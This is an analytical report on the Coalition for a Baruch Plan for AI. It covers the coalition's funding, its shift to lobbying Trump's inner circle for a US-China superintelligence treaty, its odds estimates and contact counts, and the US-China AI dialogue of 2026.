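American donors can give to the coalition through its fiscal sponsor, Anti Entropy, an established charity that accepts donations on behalf of projects without US charitable status of their own. The arrangement is not unusual, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mainly with Jaan Tallinn's money, lists Anti Entropy as the receiving charity for another of its grantees.

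### Who has paid

The Trustless Computing Association (TCA) had operated on small sums. In *Funding*, it thanks two EU bodies, EIT Digital and ECSEL-JU, its own spin-off TRUSTLESS.AI and Alexandre Horvath, who later signed the April call. Elsewhere it lists the two EU bodies as conference sponsors. TCA estimated that $80,000 would cover its essential work for 2024, including the Geneva summit. For the following three years it wanted $1.5 million, or ideally $5 million to also support partner NGOs around the world. None of this money had arrived by the winter, when the coalition reported that it still depended entirely on volunteers. The Manifund appeal, meant to pay for one full-time person and about $400 a month in digital services, raised nothing.

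The coalition received its first grant, $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in February 2025. Tallinn is one of the people Guerreschi cites as having suggested a Baruch Plan for AI. In October 2025 Ryan Kidd, a grant-maker on Manifund, gave another $10,000 through a new appeal there. Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund as part of its support for AI safety advocacy and asked Kidd for more background. Kidd promised to share more the next day. A year later, Guerreschi was still asking for the write-up, which he thought would be "the most useful thing on this page". Kidd is the only individual the coalition names as having made a grant, so his reasons would be valuable to other donors.

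In mid-2026 Guerreschi reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just notified him of a further $45,000. He called this great news but said it was less than he needed to host a planned event in Washington properly. The grant would bring the total funding of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI to $115,000, but that autumn the coalition's page still gave the total as $70,000, counting only the first two grants. The money may not have arrived by then, or Guerreschi may have overlooked it when he rewrote the page.

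The fund's own list of grants does not include the coalition or TCA in any round from 2024 to 2026. This doesn't disprove Guerreschi's account, because the list covers only the fund's main grant rounds and the awards of its Initiative Committee. The fund also makes speculation grants, which applicants can receive before a main round is complete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists these only for organisations that the main round went on to recommend, so it would not show a speculation grant to an applicant that the round did not recommend.

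A speculation grant is the most likely explanation for the missing $60,000, although neither side confirms it. Many speculation grants in the 2025 announcement are of a similar size. If so, it is a mixed sign for the coalition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that applicants with speculation grants are guaranteed consideration in the main round, so the evaluators would probably have looked at the coalition and chosen not to recommend it for more. A large 2026 grant to a project named Trustless TEE went through a different charity and has no apparent connection with TCA.

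In 2026 the same fund recommended $1,017,000 and $480,000 for PauseAI Global, about thirteen times all the grants the coalition has reported. Donors in this field are willing to fund campaigning as well as technical research, so a general dislike of advocacy alone doesn't explain the coalition's difficulty in raising money.

### Costs and appeals

Since around the end of 2025, the coalition has put its costs at about $7,500 a month. At that rate $115,000 would last a little over fifteen months, but about twenty months passed between the first grant and the autumn of 2026. The coalition must have spent less for part of that time, left some work unpaid or had income that it doesn't list. Guerreschi has mentioned "recurrent and extended funding gaps", and in early 2026 he still described the core team as all volunteers. By the autumn he had hired a part-time chief operating officer.

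His fundraising targets have grown even though he has missed most of them. In early January 2026 he wanted $150,000 to $400,000 by the end of the month to hire two or three people, plus $10,000 to $20,000 to keep going in the meantime. A few weeks later he moved the deadline to the end of February. By mid-2026 he was complaining that fundraising and administration took far too much of his time. He was considering a bid for $500,000 to $1 million, or finding a larger organisation to take on the team.

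In the autumn Guerreschi decided to ask for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and about $800,000 from institutional funders for the following eighteen months. The larger sum would let the coalition spend roughly $44,000 a month, six times its present costs, and hire a head of policy who, he says, is ready to join once the money is there.

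## How has the campaign changed since its launch, and what has it achieved?

When Guerreschi announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024, he planned to recruit NGOs first and states later. By that winter he was also targeting the superpowers. In its appeal to donors, the coalition said it planned to gather a critical mass of smaller states and also to reach Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and their advisers. It thought the superpowers' competing interests and zero-sum view of the world could make the project fail.

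Guerreschi did not want the superpowers to write the treaty. In a LessWrong post of 30 January 2025, he argued that nobody outside talks between the two governments could judge their progress until the governments published a finished text. He also expected other states to reject strict bans and inspections that they had not helped define. He proposed a constituent assembly to address both problems.

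### From an assembly to two presidents

Within the year he had turned to what he called "targeted influencer persuasion". The coalition explained why in a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum in late summer 2025. It argued that superintelligence might be only a year or so away, which ruled out slow methods. It also argued that UN negotiations take decades and can be vetoed, companies break voluntary promises when their rivals do, and national rules push development abroad. In its view, only the United States and China, which have most of the computing power and capital, could stop the race, and they would have to act together. It thought China would probably agree if Trump took the lead, so it chose to focus on Trump and the handful of people he listens to.

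By early 2026, Guerreschi was writing that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations wouldn't matter without the United States and China. He wrote that the outcome was "all in the hands of two men", Trump and Xi. Xi had repeatedly called for global AI governance, so the open question was whether Trump would support it.

Much of this reasoning is sound. A ban does need the United States and China, and Guerreschi had already spent a year failing to recruit small states. The argument is weakest on China, because a leader can call for global governance without being willing to give up superintelligence or admit foreign inspectors. And although a treaty needs both superpowers, that doesn't mean they should draft it. The objections Guerreschi raised in January 2025 apply fully to a treaty that the two settle between themselves.

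The campaign gradually dropped the assembly without a formal announcement. In 2026, Guerreschi still promised "a more effective treaty-making model" and wanted a treaty that would spread power and wealth more widely. But he no longer relied on small states to start an inclusive process. He hoped instead that two very powerful governments would deliver an inclusive result.

Guerreschi's pitch to Trump makes that harder. He tells American readers that a treaty would secure US economic leadership and "prevent Chinese dominance". *The ASI Race*, the Coalition's draft programme for a symposium in Rome, asks whether a deal could "contain China". Governments often promote an agreement at home in terms they would not use abroad, but Chinese officials, who are supposed to co-lead the treaty, can read these documents too.

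### The Deal of the Century

The coalition calls its new campaign the Deal of the Century, already the nickname of Trump's 2020 plan for the Middle East. Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, also used the phrase in *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, July 2025), which does not mention the coalition. Like the coalition, he urged Trump to secure his legacy by agreeing with China that nobody would build superintelligence. He was more specific about enforcement, suggesting that the United States could track data centres by their power consumption and threaten cyberattacks on any that broke the rules.

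In its forum post, the coalition claimed that "zero organizations" were targeting Trump's inner circle on AI. That may have been true of systematic private lobbying for a treaty, but several writers had already argued publicly for a deal. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) had urged Trump that April to strike an AI deal with China for the sake of global security and his own legacy. In November, Scher and colleagues published their design for an agreement led by the same two countries.

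The coalition added the Strategic Memo. It had a 70-page analysis by the late summer of 2025 and published version 2.6, at 356 pages, on 30 December. Elsewhere, Guerreschi gives the length as 350 pages, more than 370 or, in his forum profile, 354, and the number of sources as either 517 or 667. Version 3.0 was due at the end of January 2026, then in mid-February. By the autumn the coalition had reached version 2.9, and 3.0 was still a draft.

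The memo profiles at least fourteen people who might sway Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Pope Leo XIV. It also profiles Sam Altman and two other heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Each profile covers the person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and a way to persuade them. The coalition has also written personal open letters to most of them.

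The plan is for people who know the targets to make introductions, after which three or four targets would agree to act together and take the idea to Trump in private. They would present the treaty as "peace through strength" and as his signature achievement, with a legacy that Guerreschi says would be worth "100 Nobel Peace Prizes". They would also appeal to destiny by noting that Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch presented his plan.

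Guerreschi's main finding is that most of the targets share humanist values and are "privately uncomfortable" with an unrestrained race. He based this on articles and videos, which show what people say in public but are poor evidence of what they think in private. Several of the targets run companies in the race. Any discomfort they feel has not made them leave it, so it may not be enough to make them lobby the president.

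### The coalition's own odds

In the 2025 forum post, the coalition estimated that it had a 5–15 per cent chance of influencing Trump, and that Trump would have a 10–30 per cent chance of succeeding if it did. It put the overall chance of success at 1–3 per cent.

Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10), and multiplying the two high ones gives 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.30). The stated range is therefore too narrow at both ends. Its centre is 2 per cent, the product of the two midpoints, so the coalition may have rounded towards the middle.

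The inputs matter more than the arithmetic, and little evidence supports them. The coalition cited "warm paths" to several influencers, Trump's taste for historic gestures and a poll in which 77 per cent of US voters supported a strong AI treaty, but none of these yields a probability. A better starting point would be how often small groups with no standing in Washington have changed a president's mind on national security, but the coalition did not look for such a figure.

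The second input also covers several steps. Xi would have to agree, negotiators would have to produce a text, both countries would have to ratify it, and the ban would have to work. If each of these four steps had a 60 per cent chance, all four would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. That is within the coalition's range, but 60 per cent is generous for most of the steps.

The coalition's comparison with other approaches is the weakest part of its case. It gave traditional advocacy a 0.1 per cent chance of success and called its expected value "near zero", but called its own expected value "essentially infinite" and said its plan would beat almost any other even at 0.1 per cent. If preventing human extinction is worth that much, traditional advocacy's 0.1 per cent chance of doing so is also worth a great deal. The coalition could fairly have argued that it was cheaper, at $100,000 to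 $500,000 against $10 million to $100 million, but that argument still depends on the invented odds.

### Eighty-five contacts

Guerreschi toured the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington in October 2025. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reports that he made more than 85 contacts on the tour, when it had expected 15 to 20. They included 23 officials of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them senior advisers to two of the memo's targets. He also handed letters to staff at the three companies' offices.

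His accounts of the tour differ:

| Account | AI companies | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First update of early 2026 | 26+ meetings with policy and strategy staff | 16+ researchers and staff with ties to AI policymakers |
| Second update, weeks later | 23 officials | 18 "national security establishment engagements" |
| Reply to a LessWrong commenter | 23 policy officials | 8 national security contacts and 4 intelligence officials |

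The figures for the companies are easy to reconcile, since 23 people could have attended 26 meetings. The Washington figures are harder to reconcile, because eight plus four is twelve, not eighteen, and researchers who know policymakers are not the same group as the national security establishment. Even on the second update's figures, 44 of the 85 contacts fall outside both groups, and Guerreschi doesn't say who they were. He also calls the 85 "contacts" in one place and "meetings" in another, and a contact could be anything from an hour-long meeting to a brief exchange.

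The 23 conversations inside three leading AI companies are a respectable result for an organisation with one full-time worker. Guerreschi said the tour had also given him direct ways to reach two of his ten main targets. He did not report that anyone he met had come to support the treaty.

### Plans and events in 2026

The coalition built its 2026 plans around a meeting between Trump and Xi that it expected in April. It planned a second tour for February, covering Washington, Rome and the area around Trump's Florida home. Guerreschi then moved the tour to March and April and added a trip to the AI summit in New Delhi. For the year, he wanted at least 150 conversations with people who might introduce the coalition to its targets, 30 with the targets or their senior staff, and five to eight substantive meetings with the targets themselves.

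Guerreschi did not report the second tour or the New Delhi trip in his later updates, so they probably did not happen. He never raised the money he had said the tours required. The Rome symposium probably did not happen either. The March 2026 draft gave it a venue and a tentative date of 18 June but no confirmed partner, and Guerreschi did not mention it to donors afterwards.

The coalition published an open letter to Trump on 12 May, telling him that the deal was "yours to strike". Guerreschi says he "routed" it, but doesn't say to whom or whether anyone in the White House read it. After the Pope presented an encyclical on AI alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, the coalition published an analysis of how the Vatican and Anthropic might work together.

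In September the coalition held its first roundtable in Washington. Guerreschi had hoped for a local co-host and for junior or senior envoys from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. He has not said whether any came. He wrote that the coalition used what it learned to relaunch the roundtables as private Consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China would look like. Meeting privately may let officials speak more freely, but it makes the results almost impossible for outsiders to check.

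The coalition now claims "working channels" to four of the twelve "power brokers" it has identified, compared with routes to two of ten the year before. This is an advance if a channel means at least as much as a route did. Guerreschi names none of the four and does not explain whether a channel means contact with the person, an assistant or a friend of a friend.

Some of the coalition's targets took positions on AI in 2026 that differed from its own. In May, Bannon joined more than 60 Trump loyalists in a letter calling for domestic regulation, which asked the president to have powerful models tested and approved, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*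 (2026) relays a source's account that Amodei wanted the cooperation to exclude China, which would put him at odds with the Baruch Plan coalition on the most important point of its proposed treaty. Guerreschi had once told a LessWrong commenter that winning over Hassabis and Amodei would be enough to bring in the rest.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Meanwhile the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk. Their one previous attempt, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. That history is a reason not to assume that China is ready for a treaty and that Trump is the only obstacle.

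After Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted" and noted that Washington had not matched China's announcement.

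Few specialists expected the dialogue to lead quickly to a treaty. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices and advised against anything like arms control. The Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but warned against expecting a treaty from the September session.

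On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". Bessent then met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and called the talks very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

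In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the presidents to advance a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI, in Shenzhen the following week. The two sides would share ways of testing models before release and keeping humans in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

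These events support part of Guerreschi's strategy. He was right that Trump might deal with Xi on AI, which many people doubted, and right to expect several meetings in 2026. But a hotline and an exchange of testing methods fall far short of a binding ban on superintelligence, and both governments can keep racing with these measures in place.

There is no public evidence that the coalition influenced any of this, and Guerreschi did not claim that it had in his autumn update. Its open letter appeared the day before Trump's visit began, probably too late to affect the agenda. People with better connections were making similar arguments at the time. Beall (2026), a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon, urged Trump to leave Beijing with a mandate for a narrow framework on AI weapons and runaway AI. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, from the America First Policy Institute,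 a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the Nobel Prize argument and cited a poll in which 77 per cent backed a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The coalition's appeals include the same figure, but the deal in this poll is much smaller than the one the coalition proposes.

### The case against the strategy

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on Guerreschi's early 2026 LessWrong post, who thought the coalition should help remove Trump from office rather than try to persuade him. The commenter alleged that people committed to accelerating AI pay for Trump's AI policy, and that the coalition could never outspend them. Guerreschi replied that things other than money move Trump, and pointed to a list of 22 reasons he might be persuaded, including vanity. He added that removing Trump was very unlikely and would only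 put Vance in his place, which Guerreschi thought would make the plan "even more valid".

The commenter was not impressed by the list of reasons, one of which was that Trump, with approval ratings around 36 per cent, needed a dramatic success. The commenter compared this to betting on a gambler because he is deep in debt, when his losses are a sign of how he plays. The commenter also argued that a president who has rejected treaties will probably reject more, and that calling his conversion a surprise is a reason to expect it less. Guerreschi answered that low ratings would make Trump more open to advisers with a good plan.

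The critic is more convincing on Trump's general record. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes a president who has "essentially fused Silicon Valley and government", rolled back regulation and played down the risks of AI. The agreements with Xi show that he is open to some cooperation, but his remark about guardrails suggests its limits. However, the critic's alternative is no easier, and a campaign to unseat the president would end all the access Guerreschi has gained in Washington.

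An episode from May 2026 supports both of them. Fortune reports that many people in Washington thought Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI when technology billionaires talked him out of it. A few well-placed people can evidently change his mind on AI at the last moment, as Guerreschi's plan requires. But the people who did so came from the industry and wanted less regulation.

Another commenter liked the idea and intended to donate, but worried that the team was "odd and not-well-connected" and so would struggle to persuade important people. Guerreschi replied that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy, spent years in Miami Beach and come second in an Italian national golf championship. He cited the 85 meetings, his contacts at the Vatican and a direct relationship with the head of policy at a leading AI company, and offered further details in confidence. He said the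 main constraint was staff rather than access. His reply is a reasonable answer to the concern about connections, but not to the one about persuasion, because he gave no example of a powerful person who had changed position after talking to him.

The coalition's 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post that gave the odds did worse, standing at minus 11 votes with no comments. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, another post on the forum, also called on Xi and Trump to sign an AI safety treaty. Nobody explained their vote, but the coalition had told an audience that cares about careful estimates that its expected value was "essentially infinite". It had also asked for $60,000 within weeks, warning that it would otherwise shut down and that the window for action would close after 2025. It raised far less but carried on, and a few months later Guerreschi described the window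 as running through 2027.
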